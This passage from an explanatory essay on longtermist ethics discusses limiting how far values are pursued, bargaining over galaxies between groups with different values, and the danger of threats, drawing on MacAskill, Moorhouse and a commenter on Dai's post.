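A third remedy is to limit how far people pursue any set of values. A commenter on Dai's post argues that every reflection procedure is a stand-in for what people really want, and that the harder they pursue a stand-in, the more it diverges from what they want. The commenter imagines a high-school student who is certain she wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years, and hates it within a month. She can still leave, but if humanity converts the universe into whatever it thinks happiness is made of, it can't find out that it was wrong. The commenter would start with changes that almost nobody considers unethical, such as ending poverty,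 and then see what people think.

Nora could be cautious by splitting up her gift, but for humanity, caution could mean giving up most of what is possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if only a few futures are close to the best, it would be an extraordinary coincidence to reach one without anybody aiming at it. Caution also depends on a starting point. The commenter considers limiting changes to what people in 2026 could accept, but notes that the same rule, applied by earlier civilisations, would have made wives obey their husbands forever.

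People can bargain without agreeing about values. Suppose two groups each control 50 of 100 galaxies. One wants a pleasant, fairly ordinary civilisation and would be almost fully satisfied with a single galaxy. The other wants as much total happiness as possible, so it values each additional galaxy equally. If the first group trades 49 of its galaxies for something it wants in the one it keeps, both get nearly everything they want. The same resources can also satisfy different values. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with both.

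Both groups have much less to gain from bargaining if they want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, because neither can give any up without a significant loss. The outcome also depends on who has power when the bargaining starts. A small ruling group may not include anyone with the best values, and a majority could ban something that a minority cares about deeply.

Threats may be the worst problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care pays. If the victim pays, the money goes to purposes they may consider worthless, and if they refuse, the animals suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if suffering counts for more than happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the good in the future. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats,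 even if this requires some sacrifice, but are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that did so.

Arguments of this kind made MacAskill more hopeful overall. He previously thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. He now estimates 5 to 10%.
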